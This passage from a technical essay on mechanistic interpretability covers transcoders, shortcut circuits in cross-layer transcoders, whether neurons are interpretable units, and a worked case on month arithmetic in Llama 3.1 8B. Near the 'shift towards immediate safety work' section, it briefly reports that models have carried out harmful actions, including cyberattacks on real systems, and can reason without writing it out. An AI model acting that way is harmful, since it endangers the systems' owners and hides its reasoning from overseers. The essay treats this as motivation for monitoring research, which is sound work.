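which depends on what each active neuron reads and writes. It doesn't depend on arbitrary details such as the order of the neurons, or whether someone has doubled a neuron's input weights and halved its output weights. Computing the whole matrix would be very expensive, so Olah multiplies both Jacobians by a random vector $v$ and penalises $\lVert J_{MLP}v - J_{TC}v\rVert^2$, which is proportional to the full penalty on average.

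In the toy model, Jacobian matching removed the memorising latent, although the latents for the three coordinates were still slightly rotated. It should also detect the faulty transcoder for the copying model. When $a$, $b$ and the earlier copy $e$ are all 1, the MLP's output responds only to $e$ and the transcoder's only to $a$ and $b$, so their Jacobians with respect to $(a,b,e)$ are $(0,0,1)$ and $(1,1,0)$, even though their outputs agree on every normal input.

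Olah warns that a transcoder could correct its Jacobian without correcting its mechanism, by adding a few latents like $ReLU(100x - 99.99)$. At $x=1$ this latent is only 0.01, so it hardly affects the output or a penalty on total activation, but its slope is 100. A tanh penalty discourages such latents because it comes closer to counting how many are active.

A perfect match between the transcoder's Jacobian and the MLP's might not be desirable. Suppose a feature is spread over ten neurons that also serve other features. When the feature is active, the MLP's Jacobian has one strong component for that feature and nine weak ones for the neurons' other roles. Olah considers the weak ones a by-product of superposition that a transcoder shouldn't copy.

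That makes it hard to know how high a transcoder should score. In *Sparse mixtures of linear transforms*, Lindsey, Chen and colleagues measured the cosine similarity between the Jacobians of transcoders and MLPs in an 18-layer language model, and it appeared to fall as the transcoders got larger. Part of the mismatch is unavoidable, because a transcoder with 50 active latents can respond to changes in at most 50 independent directions of its input, while an MLP can respond to many more. When they replaced the latents with sparsely active linear maps, which don't have this limit, the match improved at the same sparsity. But the limit depends on the number of active latents, not the total number, so it doesn't explain why larger transcoders did worse. Memorisation is one possible cause, since a larger transcoder has more latents to spare for narrow purposes. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*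 (2026) reports that transcoders also score 0.1 to 0.2 lower than the MLP's own neurons in the late layers of Gemma 3 models.

### Cross-layer transcoders that skip a step

A cross-layer transcoder (CLT) has another way to get the right output by the wrong mechanism, because its latents can write to MLPs many layers later. *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits*, a paper from the 2026 ICML conference, demonstrates this on a small model whose weights the researchers set by hand. The inputs $a$, $b$, $c$ and $d$ are each 1 or −1, and the model checks whether $a$ differs from $b$ and $c$ also differs from $d$. The first MLP computes four intermediate values:

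$$q_1 = ReLU(a-b-1), \quad q_2 = ReLU(b-a-1), \quad q_3 = ReLU(c-d-1), \quad q_4 = ReLU(d-c-1).$$

The second MLP combines them:

$$t = ReLU(q_1+q_2+q_3+q_4-1).$$

One of $q_1$ and $q_2$ is 1 if $a$ and $b$ differ, and one of $q_3$ and $q_4$ is 1 if $c$ and $d$ differ. The result $t$ is therefore 1 only if both pairs differ.

The researchers trained a CLT and a set of per-layer transcoders on all 16 inputs. Both reconstructed the outputs of the two MLPs perfectly. The per-layer transcoder for the second MLP read the intermediate values, just as the MLP does. But with a strong enough sparsity penalty, the CLT used no latents in the second layer. Its first-layer latents detected combinations of the four inputs and wrote directly to the outputs of both MLPs. An attribution graph based on this CLT would show two parallel one-step circuits instead of the model's single two-step circuit.

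It is easy to write down such a shortcut. This single layer of four latents gives the right value of $t$ on all 16 inputs:

$$ReLU(a-b+c-d-3) + ReLU(a-b-c+d-3) + ReLU(b-a+c-d-3) + ReLU(b-a-c+d-3).$$

Each term is 1 for one of the four inputs on which both pairs differ, and 0 for the other 15.

CLT training encourages shortcuts because it favors one latent that writes to several layers over a separate latent for each layer. A typical penalty depends on the length of the latent's concatenated decoder vectors. Writing equally long vectors to four layers instead of one multiplies this length by $\sqrt4 = 2$, whereas four separate latents would incur four times the penalty of one. If the CLT uses TopK, which limits only the number of active latents, writing to extra layers doesn't count toward the limit.

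Shortcuts can be practical even though shallow networks usually need many more units. To check ten pairs instead of two, the layered model would need 21 neurons and the shortcut 1,024 latents, but only one of those latents would be active at a time, and the penalty depends on active latents. A CLT with millions of latents could hold many tables of this size, but not tables for every deep computation, since the number of latents doubles with each additional pair.

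### Tests on unfamiliar inputs

An obvious check is to try inputs other than 1 and −1. This works less well than one might hope, because the shortcut above agrees with the model on *every* input between −1 and 1. If both pairs differ by more than 1, the two formulas are identical. If either pair differs by less than 1, both formulas give 0, because the other pair can't differ by more than 2. Exposing the shortcut takes an input outside this range, such as $a=2$, $b=-1$ and $c=d=1$, for which the model outputs 1 and the shortcut outputs 0. (The CLT that the researchers trained might fail sooner than this hand-made version.)

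An intervention can expose the shortcut on an ordinary input. On $(1,-1,1,-1)$, the researcher sets the intermediate values that the second MLP reads to 0. The model's result drops from 1 to 0, but the shortcut still gives 1 because it doesn't use those values.

Repeated addition and long multiplication always give the same product, but they are different procedures. Someone who only wants to predict a model's outputs can reasonably ignore such differences unless getting the mechanism wrong leads to wrong predictions on new inputs. But a researcher who wants to monitor or edit an intermediate result has to know whether the model produces one.

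### Evidence from language models

The evidence that CLTs take shortcuts in language models is weaker, because nobody knows the true circuits. When the same researchers trained a CLT on GPT-2 small, the first layer had far more active latents than later layers, often over three times as many. Per-layer transcoders trained in the same way had similar numbers in every layer.

In *Cross-Layer TopK*, Zhuo, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found a milder version of this in Qwen3-8B. Their CLT had 360 active latents per token to distribute over 36 layers. The third layer got 13.8, although the early layers were easy to reconstruct, and the last layer got 0.9. Zhuo and colleagues attribute this to the low penalty for writing to later layers. However, most of the layers from 10 to 22 got 12 to 14 latents each, and these include the hardest layers to reconstruct, so this CLT hadn't moved most of its computation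 to the early layers.

A preference for early latents can be appropriate, because when several layers strengthen the same signal, a CLT is meant to merge them. On the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", per-layer transcoders gave a path of seven Copenhagen latents, which a CLT reduced to latents in the first layer. The Anthropic researchers who developed CLTs regard this as mostly helpful. But they point out that the CLT's graph also hides a chain in which Copenhagen and Denmark latents activate each other, and that the CLT is unfaithful if the model works that way.

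The per-layer transcoders and the CLT disagree most strikingly on the MIT software licence, which Gemma 2 2B has memorised. After "publish, distribute, sublicense, and/or", the model predicts "sell". The per-layer transcoders had latents in late layers that represented lists of present-tense verbs. These latents activated on 11 of 20 new prompts containing such lists and on none of 20 controls. Steering against them changed the prediction to "selling" and had a similar effect on an invented licence. The researchers found no counterpart in the CLT, whose graph led mainly back to the first two layers, as if the model had looked up the text.

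The steering result makes me doubt the CLT's account, because the original model responded to a general grammatical signal that the CLT left out. The researchers acknowledge that this doesn't prove the per-layer account is right. To test whether one layer depends on another, they suggest blocking the later layer from reading what the earlier one wrote. If the behaviour persists, the layers were probably contributing to the same signal in parallel. If it disappears, the later layer probably depended on the earlier one's output.

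### A language model with known MLP units

In *Sparse Transformer*, Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina (2026) built a language model that allows a transcoder to be compared with the true units of an MLP. They trained the five-layer model on short children's stories. Each MLP has 8,192 neurons, but only the eight most active contribute on any token, so the MLP's output is a sum of eight known vectors. The neurons are also fairly easy to interpret. Given a description of a neuron, another language model could tell whether it was active on new text with 86.6% accuracy, compared with 60.5% for neurons in an ordinary model with the same loss and 50% for guessing.

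The researchers trained an SAE and a transcoder on the third layer's MLP, giving each 8,192 latents with eight active at a time. For every true neuron they found the most similar latent and averaged the cosine similarities:

| Measure | SAE | Transcoder |
|---|---|---|
| Normalised reconstruction error | 0.038 | 0.010 |
| Match with the vectors that neurons write | 0.465 | 0.709 |
| Match with the vectors that neurons read | not applicable | 0.564 |

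The transcoder's error was 3.8 times lower, and it matched the written vectors 52.6% better. It also did better with other levels and types of sparsity. This is good evidence that learning an MLP's computation can recover its units better than learning to reconstruct its output.

The average similarity of 0.564 is less impressive in absolute terms. It corresponds to an angle of about 56 degrees, and random directions would score roughly 0.24 because each neuron is matched with the best of 8,192 candidates. This mismatch matters because the directions neurons read determine when they activate. The transcoder could have copied the MLP exactly, but training didn't find that solution. However, the average counts rarely active neurons as much as common ones, while the reconstruction error mostly reflects the common ones. A latent could also read a different direction from a neuron and still behave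 the same way, if real inputs hardly vary along the part that differs. The mismatch therefore doesn't show that the transcoder uses a different mechanism for most tokens.

Tests on this model can show which of two methods recovers known units better, and that a very low error doesn't guarantee recovering them, but not how often transcoders are faithful in ordinary models. The MLP had the same form as the transcoder, which made the test unusually favourable to transcoders. Korznikov and colleagues also acknowledge that such a small model, trained on simple stories, has few abstract features to recover.

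An ordinary MLP may not have a comparable list of true units. The researchers trained a dense MLP with 1,024 neurons to imitate the sparse one, with an error of 0.078. Each dense neuron drew most of its activity from about 150 sparse ones. If a transcoder trained on the dense MLP recovered the original sparse neurons, they would be a meaningful description of the dense MLP, but not the units it physically uses. For an MLP in superposition, "the same mechanism" has to mean that features depend on other features in the same way, not that the neurons are the same.

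### Matching the model at every layer

There is a limit to how far a transcoder's mechanism can differ from the MLP's. Olah notes that each transcoder replaces a single step and has to predict the true state of the residual stream after just one nonlinearity. He compares this to sorting algorithms. Many algorithms can sort a list, but two that have the same contents in memory after every step are probably the same algorithm.

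This is a good argument for per-layer transcoders, although the absolute-value toy shows that a transcoder can still get the mechanism wrong within one step. The argument is much weaker for CLTs. In the model with two pairs, the CLT reproduced the state after each MLP perfectly, but computed the second state directly from the input. In the sorting analogy, the CLT is like a program that calculates each intermediate list from the original list instead of the previous one, so its memory matches at every step even though it doesn't follow the algorithm.

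### Mistakes that interventions would miss

Interventions on the original model provide a more direct check. In attribution graphs built with CLTs, the influence of one latent on another had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the effect of ablating the first latent in the original model. Applying the same perturbation to the original model and the local replacement model produced changes with a cosine similarity of about 0.8 one layer later, but the differences grew considerably over further layers. Attribution graphs therefore seem fairly reliable over short distances but less so over long ones.

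Some of this agreement is nearly automatic. If a graph has a direct edge from latent A to latent B, and attention stays fixed, suppressing A almost has to reduce B, because the same weights determine both the edge and the result of the experiment. The effects downstream of B are the informative part. The researchers also tended to intervene on groups of latents, check only the direction of the effect, and choose the layer where the effect was largest. A graph with the wrong mechanism could pass this test if it predicted the right direction.

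The usual interventions would not reveal either mistake in the toy models. On $p$, subtracting the memorising latent's contribution from the MLP's output leaves 0, as the transcoder predicts, even though the MLP never treated $p$ as a unit. In the model with two pairs, suppose a researcher suppresses the CLT latent for $(1,-1,1,-1)$ by removing what it writes to the first MLP's output. This deletes the intermediate values, so the second MLP's result drops to 0. The CLT's graph predicts the same drop, but only because in the graph the latent writes the result directly.

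As with the copying model, a researcher has to change what the original MLP reads to catch these mistakes. Comparing Jacobians covers all small changes at once. In the model with two pairs, the second MLP's result responds to each intermediate value at a rate of 1 when both pairs differ. The CLT has no active latents in that layer, so its rate is 0. This comparison could also flag a CLT that had merely merged several layers that strengthen one signal, which a researcher might consider acceptable. Because it covers only small changes around the inputs the researcher tries, it can't rule out a different response to an unfamiliar input such as $a=2$.

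## Neurons compared with learned features as units to patch

A transcoder is a substitute for an MLP, so it can misrepresent the MLP's mechanism. Researchers accept that risk and the extra training because they expect the MLP's own neurons to respond to too many unrelated things to be easy to interpret. Recent work gives reason to doubt this. If neurons are nearly as easy to interpret as learned latents, researchers could patch the neurons directly and avoid the risk of using a substitute.

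### Neurons and output coordinates

Part of the case against neurons rested on the agreement circuits of Marks and colleagues, whose "neurons" were the coordinates of activations such as MLP outputs. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) repeated the test on Llama 3.1 8B with true neurons, which are read before the MLP's second matrix, the "down-projection", turns them into an output.

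Each MLP in this model has 14,336 neurons and an output with 4,096 coordinates. The nonlinearity acts on each neuron separately, which creates pressure during training for features to align with neurons. This makes the neurons a privileged basis, unlike the output coordinates. Changing one neuron typically alters all 4,096 output coordinates, so one node in a neuron circuit can correspond to thousands in an output circuit. When nodes were selected with integrated gradients, neuron circuits were about 100 times smaller than output circuits. Circuits of SAE latents were somewhat smaller still.

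### How RelP assigns credit

Arora and colleagues closed the remaining gap by choosing the neurons with RelP, a variant of attribution patching. Like attribution patching, it multiplies the difference in a neuron's value between two prompts by a gradient. But it takes the gradient in a simplified copy of the model, with four changes:

- The scale used in normalisation stays fixed at its value on the prompt.
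- The attention weights stay fixed too.
- SiLU is $z\,\sigma(z)$, where $\sigma$ is the sigmoid function. The factor $\sigma(z)$ stays fixed, so SiLU becomes multiplication by a constant.
- Where the model multiplies two readings of its input, as in a gated MLP, each reading gets half the gradient.

If $n_u$ and $n_u'$ are the neuron's values on the two prompts, its score is

$$(n_u - n_u')\,\frac{\partial M_{simplified}}{\partial n_u}.$$

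The half rule stops RelP from counting the same effect twice. A gated neuron whose two readings are $g=2$ and $u=3$ has a value of $SiLU(2)\cdot 3$, or about 5.3. Multiplying each reading by its ordinary gradient credits $g$ with 6.5 and $u$ with 5.3, for a total of 11.8. RelP credits each with 2.6, so the credits add up to the neuron's value.

RelP needs one backward pass, while Arora and colleagues used ten for integrated gradients. However, RelP ignores any effect a neuron has by changing where later heads attend, and taking more steps would not correct this. RelP is best understood as a way of ranking neurons, and Arora and colleagues tested the resulting circuits in the original model.

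### Neuron circuits for agreement and state capitals

Arora and colleagues found that about 200 neurons were enough for nearly all of the subject-verb agreement behaviour in Llama 3.1 8B, which has almost 460,000 neurons at each position. When they set all the other neurons to their average values, the model kept nearly its full preference for the correct verb form. When they set only the 200 to their averages, it lost nearly all of that preference. Circuits of latents from SAEs on the MLP outputs did about equally well, even though they could include the SAE's error term as a node. Neurons also worked well when the researchers chose them without contrast pairs, by comparing each neuron's value with 0.

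This removes the main quantitative argument for SAEs on this task. It doesn't provide a complete circuit, because the test ablates only neurons and the attention heads still respond to whatever reaches them. The IOI circuit had the opposite gap, since it identified attention heads but didn't account for the MLPs. The connections are also hard to interpret, because starting from the top 1,000 neurons, the researchers needed about 100,000 edges to exceed 80% faithfulness.

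They then looked for the path from Dallas through Texas to Austin that Anthropic had found with a cross-layer transcoder. In Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, 257 neurons had high scores on this prompt. The researchers picked out 23 whose automatically generated descriptions seemed meaningful and sorted them into six groups: "capital", "state", "Dallas", "Texas", "say a capital" and "say Austin". Multiplying a group's activations by a constant changed the model's top prediction for every group except "state". For example, suppressing the "Texas" group made the model name the capitals of other states.

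The match with the earlier graph is less striking than it sounds, because the researchers selected 23 of the 257 neurons by hand and chose the strength of each intervention. The labels are also loose. In the "Dallas" group, one neuron's description is mainly about Houston and the other's is about various places in Texas. The interventions are better evidence than the labels. Changing the strength of one "say a capital" neuron in layer 23 could switch the top answer from the capital to the state in most of a set of 50 similar questions. That supports claim 3, that the model uses this neuron to choose between the two kinds of answer. The result leaves open whether the neuron combines "capital" with "Texas" or receives an instruction that earlier components have already prepared.

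### Transcoder latents that copy neurons

Transcoders might still find structure that neurons miss. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* looks for it in 13 public transcoders for Gemma, Qwen and Llama models. The researchers count each gated neuron as two units, one for positive values and one for negative values. When the gate reading $g$ is large, $SiLU(g)$ is close to $g$, so the neuron's value is roughly

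$$gu = \frac{(g+u)^2 - (g-u)^2}{4}.$$

This is strongly positive when $g+u$ is large and strongly negative when $g-u$ is large, so each sign has its own direction in the input. A *neuron feature* is a transcoder latent that nearly copies one of these units. Its encoder vector must closely align with the unit's input direction, and its decoder vector with the vector the neuron writes. The usual threshold for both cosine similarities is 0.6 or 0.7.

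In the late layers of Gemma 3 models, neuron features account for 58% of all latent activations in the 1-billion-parameter model and 83% in the 27-billion-parameter one. They make up only 6% and 37% of the dictionary, respectively, but activate over ten times as often as other latents on average. They are rare in early layers. In attribution graphs for particular prompts, they make up at least 40% of the late-layer nodes for all but one of the transcoders.

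To see which latents are reproducible, the researchers trained pairs of transcoders on layer 22 of Gemma 3 4B that differed only in their random starting weights. A latent recurs if the other transcoder has one with a similar encoder and decoder:

| Latents in the transcoder | Latents that recur | Neuron features | Neuron features that recur | Share of recurring latents that are neuron features |
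|---|---|---|---|---|
| 32,000 | 9,800 | 8,100 | 7,600 | 78% |
| 256,000 | 20,400 | 14,200 | 12,600 | 62% |
| 1 million | 22,000 | 11,500 | 10,500 | 48% |

Roughly nine in ten neuron features recur across training runs at every transcoder size, while nearly all the latents added by widening the transcoder appear in only one run. The largest dictionary has about as many recurring latents as the MLP has units (20,480, counting each sign separately). Neuron features made up only 13–25% of activations in these transcoders, far less than in the public ones, so their share depends heavily on the training method.

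The Jacobian results support the same conclusion. Comparing the Jacobians of a transcoder and the MLP tests whether the two respond alike to small changes in input. On layer 22 of Gemma 3 4B, the cosine similarity was about 0.3. The neuron features alone also reached about 0.3, while all the other latents together reached only about 0.05.

This measure somewhat penalizes latents that combine neurons. Suppose each latent stands for a feature that $s$ neurons carry equally, and the neurons read and write in perpendicular directions. Even perfect latents could then score at most $1/\sqrt{s}$, because the MLP responds separately through each neuron. The limit is 0.32 for ten neurons and 0.05 for 400. The observed 0.05 therefore makes it unlikely that most of the other latents faithfully combine a handful of neurons each, but they might still combine hundreds.

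Many of the latents that weren't neuron features may partly reflect their random initialization. In transcoders that keep a fixed number of latents active, these latents often stayed close to their starting directions, with a median cosine similarity of 0.48, while the median for neuron features was near 0. In JumpReLU transcoders, most of the latents that were ever active had moved far from their starting directions, whether or not they matched neurons.

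Another experiment started each latent from a neuron's direction. Training preserved the match, with 92% of latents ending at an encoder similarity above 0.5 to some neuron, compared with 11% after a random start. The transcoder also reached the same loss faster. A dictionary built around the MLP's own neurons and one that mostly isn't therefore meet the training objective almost equally well, which is a good reason not to treat the second kind as a discovery about the model.

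### What transcoders still do better

Transcoders reconstruct the MLP's output much more accurately than a few neurons can. When the researchers kept only the strongest neurons in Gemma 3 4B, the error was larger than the variance of the output. Adding a learned linear correction brought the model's predictions closer to the originals than transcoders did, although the reconstruction remained worse. The researchers infer that some of what transcoders capture doesn't matter for behaviour. That is plausible, but they trained the correction partly to match the model's predictions, and transcoders usually aren't trained to do that, so the comparison favours neurons.

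Transcoders have a clearer advantage with specific concepts. For each of 1,500 two-word phrases, the researchers found the neuron and the transcoder latent that best detected it. The neurons scored 0.988 on average, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance. But in the text that activated each unit most, the latents were responding to the intended phrase in 75.6% of cases and the neurons in almost none. A neuron can separate the test sentences while responding much more strongly to something else, so a label based on its test score would be wrong.

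Latents can also separate the meanings of a mixed neuron. On a prompt about translating the Russian word for "red", Gemma 3 4B activated three neurons in layer 22 that each had other meanings too, and the layer had no neuron dedicated to "red". Transcoder latents combined two to four neurons and responded to "red" alone. When such a latent was active, the corresponding neuron's activations formed a cluster separate from its unrelated activations. In this case the latent is a better unit than any of the neurons, at least for describing what the MLP's activity means.

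The researchers aren't sure that the model itself represents the phrases and the colour in this way. They also list several limits on their main results. They studied base models that had not been further trained as assistants, mostly on English text, and only the strongest neuron activations. The 13 transcoders all imitate a single layer of a dense model. The researchers did not characterise the many latents that recur in JumpReLU transcoders without matching a neuron. They tested faithfulness by comparing Jacobians, not with interventions.

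### The dispute over polysemantic neurons

*Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (Cammarata, October 2026), from the interpretability company Goodfire, makes a stronger claim for neurons. It treats the positive and negative activations of each neuron as separate "poles" and estimates that about 90% of the poles in Qwen3-32B have one main job, another 7% have two related jobs, and 2–4% remain unexplained.

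Cammarata argues that researchers mistook ordinary generalisation for an arbitrary mixture of concepts. A well-known neuron in an image model responds to cat faces and the fronts of cars, and he now describes it as a detector of V-shaped contours. According to IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean' Says the Researcher Who Helped Prove AI*, it also responds to V-shaped flames and fox faces, while rounded shapes suppress it. This is a good reinterpretation because it predicts responses that "cats and cars" does not.

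Another of his examples is harder to count as one job. A language neuron that first detected "iy" came to detect "diy" and then "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". This history explains how the meanings ended up in the same neuron. But someone who knew only that the neuron detects "iy" wouldn't expect it to respond to "do it yourself", and patching it could still transfer either meaning. Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind, objected that the essay defines a single meaning too loosely.

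The percentages depend on that definition. Cammarata notes that they also change with how he treats weak activations, which tend to add related meanings, and he calls the audit preliminary. In 2023 he found only 1.7% of the neurons in GPT-2 XL interpretable. According to Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all*, he now thinks about 70% of a random sample of 500 have one main meaning. The model hasn't changed, so the increase must come from better tools, a different standard or both. In a survey of reactions to the essay, thezvi also warned against reading the change from 1.7% to 90% as a like-for-like improvement.

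The companion paper from November, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), reports more systematic tests on Qwen3.6-35B-A3B. This mixture-of-experts model splits each MLP into many small ones, called experts, and runs only a few of them on each token. Ablating the weakest 92.2% of neuron activations in the experts raised the model's loss by 2.9%. The researchers then grouped each neuron's strong activations by the upstream neurons that caused them and the downstream neurons that used them. For most neurons, a single group accounted for all or nearly all of the causal effect.

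Tigges and colleagues also had AI agents write a description of each neuron from experiments. Given the description, another model could distinguish text that activated the neuron from random text with 95% accuracy. This is a fairly easy test, since even a vague description may rule out random text. More impressively, activations simulated from the descriptions repaired 73% of the repairable damage from ablating the neuron. That result applies to strong activations, and Tigges and colleagues acknowledge that some neurons really are polysemantic.

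A 2.9% rise in average loss can also hide a large failure on rare text. If the loss doubled on one typical token in every 1,000, the average would rise by only 0.1%. Weak activations that hardly matter on ordinary text could be important for the kind of behaviour a safety researcher wants to find.

*LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) applies the sparsity test to 23 open models with the same 2.9% limit. Larger Gemma 3 models needed a smaller share of their neurons on each token, falling from 37.9% to 21.5%, but the largest still needed about twenty times as many neurons as the smallest. A complete explanation of one prediction could therefore get longer as models grow, even if each neuron becomes easier to label. Nanda also worries that understanding part of what each neuron does won't guarantee a complete picture, because a familiar neuron may have an unexpected role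 in combination with others.

One can accept much of Goodfire's evidence and still believe in superposition. In *I don't expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, Linsefors (2026) expects models to compress features into overlapping directions in the residual stream but not in the neurons. She argues that the residual stream needs compression much more, and that superposition everywhere would cause too much interference. If she is right, neurons are good units for patching MLPs, but researchers who want to patch the residual stream still need another way to find directions.

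It is also unclear how well the findings transfer to the leading laboratories' models, whose architectures are secret. In *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, testingthewaters (2026) expects at least some of them to transfer, but emphasises that researchers want interpretability partly to anticipate behaviour in unfamiliar situations. A neuron's description comes from the text someone tested it on, so, like a latent's label, it may not hold when the prompts change.

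### Training models with fewer connections

One can also train a model to have simpler neurons in the first place. OpenAI's *Understanding neural networks through sparse circuits* (2025) describes language models in which the vast majority of weights are 0, so each neuron connects to only a few others. On one task, the model has to close a string in Python code with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. The circuit uses five channels of the residual stream, two MLP neurons and parts of one attention layer:

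1. The model writes single and double quotes to separate channels.
2. The two neurons turn these into a signal for "any quote" and a signal for which kind it is.
3. An attention head uses the first signal to find the opening quote and copies the second signal to the end of the string.
4. The model predicts the matching quote.

This circuit still performs the task after the researchers remove the rest of the model, and the model fails if they delete the circuit's few connections. The input to each neuron is also visible, which helps show what it computes. If the first two channels hold clean values $s$ and $d$, each 0 or 1, then "any quote" is $s+d$ and the kind of quote is $d-s$, both linear functions of the input. By the linear standard, these neurons would be rearranging information already available, although they might also be removing interference. In an ordinary model, thousands of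 connections would make this much harder to work out.

At a fixed size, setting more of a model's weights to 0 makes it easier to interpret but worse at predicting text. Larger sparse models improve this trade-off, but OpenAI's were much smaller than frontier models, were inefficient to train, and still had large parts that nobody had interpreted. These models show that understandable circuits can exist, but not that models already in use have them.

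### A shift towards immediate safety work

Two major laboratories have moved away from trying to understand whole models. In December 2025, Smith described Google DeepMind's shift from ambitious reverse-engineering to problems that bear more directly on safety in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*. A year later, in *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) reported that Anthropic's team now favours work likely to affect AI safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months.

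Lindsey gives several reasons. More capable models can solve more problems without writing out their reasoning, so developers may need to monitor activations directly. Models have also carried out harmful actions, including cyberattacks on real systems, and investigators need to find out why. The team also wants to anticipate how training will shape a model's alignment.

A monitor can work if an activation reliably carries a concept (claim 2), whether or not it corresponds to a neuron. But an investigation into why a model took an action needs to establish what the model used (claim 3), and often where that information arose (claim 4). Neurons have a practical advantage for such investigations because they are already part of the model, so an investigator can compare several stages of training without first training a new dictionary for each one.

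### What a neuron patch can establish

Patching neuron $u$ from another run changes the MLP's output by exactly

$$(n_u' - n_u)\,w_u.$$

This has the same form as a patch of a transcoder latent, but the model itself computes $n_u$. No error term remains, because the neurons' contributions add up to the whole output (apart from any constant bias). Patching whole neurons also avoids the dormant pathways that Makelov and colleagues found, because each neuron receives a value it had in the other run.

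Patching a neuron shows its effect only on the tested prompts, which isn't enough to label what the neuron represents. The neuron in layer 23 of Llama strongly affects whether the model names a capital, but it might have other effects on prompts about other subjects. A researcher can limit the claim about the neuron to prompts like those tested, or find other texts that activate it and repeat the patch on them. If a concept is spread over many neurons, patching one may have almost no effect, so the researcher has to patch them at the same time.

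A neuron patch can't distinguish computing from relaying either. Gated neurons make this easy to see because they multiply two readings, and multiplication can combine two concepts without a threshold. Let $a$ and $b$ be 0 or 1, and let $e$ be a copy of "$a$ and $b$" from an earlier layer. Consider two possible neurons:

$$n_{compute} = SiLU(5a)\cdot b, \qquad n_{relay} = SiLU(5e)\cdot e.$$

On ordinary inputs, both neurons activate at about 4.97 when $a$ and $b$ are both 1, and at 0 otherwise. If they write the same vector, patching either one has the same effect on every prompt. But in the test at the MLP's input, when the researcher switches $b$ on with $a=1$ and $e$ held at 0, the first neuron rises to 4.97 and the second stays at 0.

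With a neuron, the researcher does not need to check that a transcoder latent responds in the same way as the MLP, but finding the directions for $b$ and $e$ in the MLP's input is just as difficult.

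## Worked case: addition in Llama 3.1 8B

Arithmetic is convenient for testing what an MLP does with its input because a researcher can vary each number separately and knows the right answer for every combination. It is also one of the few behaviours that researchers have traced from whole layers down to individual neurons. This section's main example is the question "What month is six months after August?"

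### What component patching showed

Stolfo, Belinkov and Sachan (2023), in *A Mechanistic Interpretation of Arithmetic Reasoning in Language Models*, patched the outputs of whole MLP and attention layers in GPT-J, a 6-billion-parameter model, on questions like "How much is 25 plus 7?" They found large effects in the first MLP at the numbers and, at the last token, in attention layers 11 to 18 and the MLPs around layer 20. This suggested that attention carries the numbers to the end of the prompt and that the late MLPs turn them into a result.

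To check whether the late MLPs were instead passing on the two numbers, the researchers used pairs of questions with different numbers but the same answer, such as 25 + 7 and 14 + 18. If an MLP's output carries only the answer, swapping that output between the two questions should change nothing. The late MLPs' share of the total effect of all MLPs fell from 40.2% to 4.4%, while the effects of the attention layers kept much the same pattern. Three other models gave similar results.

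The 4.4% is probably somewhat too low. The score averages the relative rise in the new answer's probability and the relative fall in the old one's. When the two answers are the same number, the two terms nearly cancel for small changes, so a patch that raises the answer's probability by 10% scores less than 0.5%. The shift in the layers with the largest effect, from 19 and 20 to 14–18, also supports the conclusion.

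Stolfo and colleagues also found that the late MLPs accounted for only 8.7% of the effect when the model had to repeat a number from the prompt, so these MLPs do more than output numbers. This is good evidence about where the result appears, but it doesn't identify the algorithm. The late MLPs could look up memorised sums, add digit by digit, or combine many rough rules and still get the same patching scores.

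### Two ways to get from August to February

Two obvious algorithms would answer the question about August. The model could add modulo 12, moving six places round a circle of months from August to February. Or it could convert August to 8, compute 6 + 8 = 14, and convert 14 to February.

In *Arithmetic in the Wild*, Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026) concluded that Llama 3.1 8B first computes the ordinary sum, such as 14, rather than adding modulo 12. Modular addition had seemed likely because earlier work had found that language models represent months and weekdays in circles, and that small transformers trained on modular addition use circular representations to do it.

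The model answered every months question correctly when the sum was at most 12, but only 68% when the sum was between 13 and 24, and 31% when it was between 25 and 36. If the model added months on a circle, accuracy shouldn't drop when the answer passes December, because the step from December to January is like any other. The drop is only weak evidence against the circle, since the model could have been trained on fewer questions that cross the end of a year.

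The researchers then used distributed alignment search (DAS) to look for three variables at the last token: the starting month, the number of months to add, and the answer. Just before the MLP in layer 18, they could change the starting month or the number to add separately by patching an eight-dimensional subspace. Just after this MLP, patching the starting month mostly failed, while patching the answer worked 85% of the time. They saw the same change at this MLP for weekdays and hours.

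At this point the answer might have been 14 or "February". The researchers also looked for a circle of months at the last token and couldn't reliably find one before layers 22 to 25. That fits the two-step account, but they searched only the five directions in which the activations varied most, so they could have missed a smaller circle.

### Patching between sums and months

The decisive experiments patched activations from one kind of prompt into another. Feucht and colleagues had trained one subspace on months questions and another on prompts like "6+8=". They combined the two subspaces and patched only that part of the residual stream, in both directions. Each result at layer 18 counts against a different account:

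| What happened after the patch | What it counts against |
|---|---|
| The activation from "6+8=" made months questions produce "February" | A representation of the sum that only months questions use |
| The activation from "six months after August" made addition prompts produce 14, and never made a month more likely | An answer that is already stored as "February" |
| Months questions with sums of 3 and 15 made addition prompts produce different numbers | Addition modulo 12, which would give 3 in both cases |
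| Even questions that the model got wrong yielded the right sum in 63% of interventions | A memorised list of months questions and answers |

The third result is the strongest evidence against addition modulo 12. Three months and fifteen months after December are both March, so if the layer had already added modulo 12, the sum would be the same for both. The hypothesis could still hold if the model also stored how many times the count had passed December. But on the addition prompt, the model would then have to convert "March, one year later" into 15, which seems far-fetched when it could just have stored 15.

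The fourth result also shows that many of the mistakes occur after a successful addition, when the model converts the sum to a month. For "twenty months after October", the sum is 30 and the right answer is June. The model gets this wrong, but patching the activation from this question into an addition prompt can reveal the 30.

Patching from months to addition produced the expected sum in only just over 60% of cases, even counting those where the model produced the sum plus 100, such as 114 instead of 14. In the other direction, accuracy was at least 40% for months, weekdays and hours, and for months it was about as high as the model's normal accuracy. The two subspaces came from separate training runs, neither of which had rewarded turning 6 + 8 into February. This is reassuring, because a flexible alignment map that had only memorised its own task would not be expected to work across tasks.

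The evidence for weekdays is weaker, because the researchers chose how to number the days after seeing the results. Counting Monday as 1 gave sums that were consistently 4 too low, so they counted it as 5 instead. In a later experiment, they got the best results by counting Saturday as 0. The two choices agree if only the last digit matters, since Saturday is 10 when Monday is 5. The researchers admit that they don't understand why the model would number the days this way.

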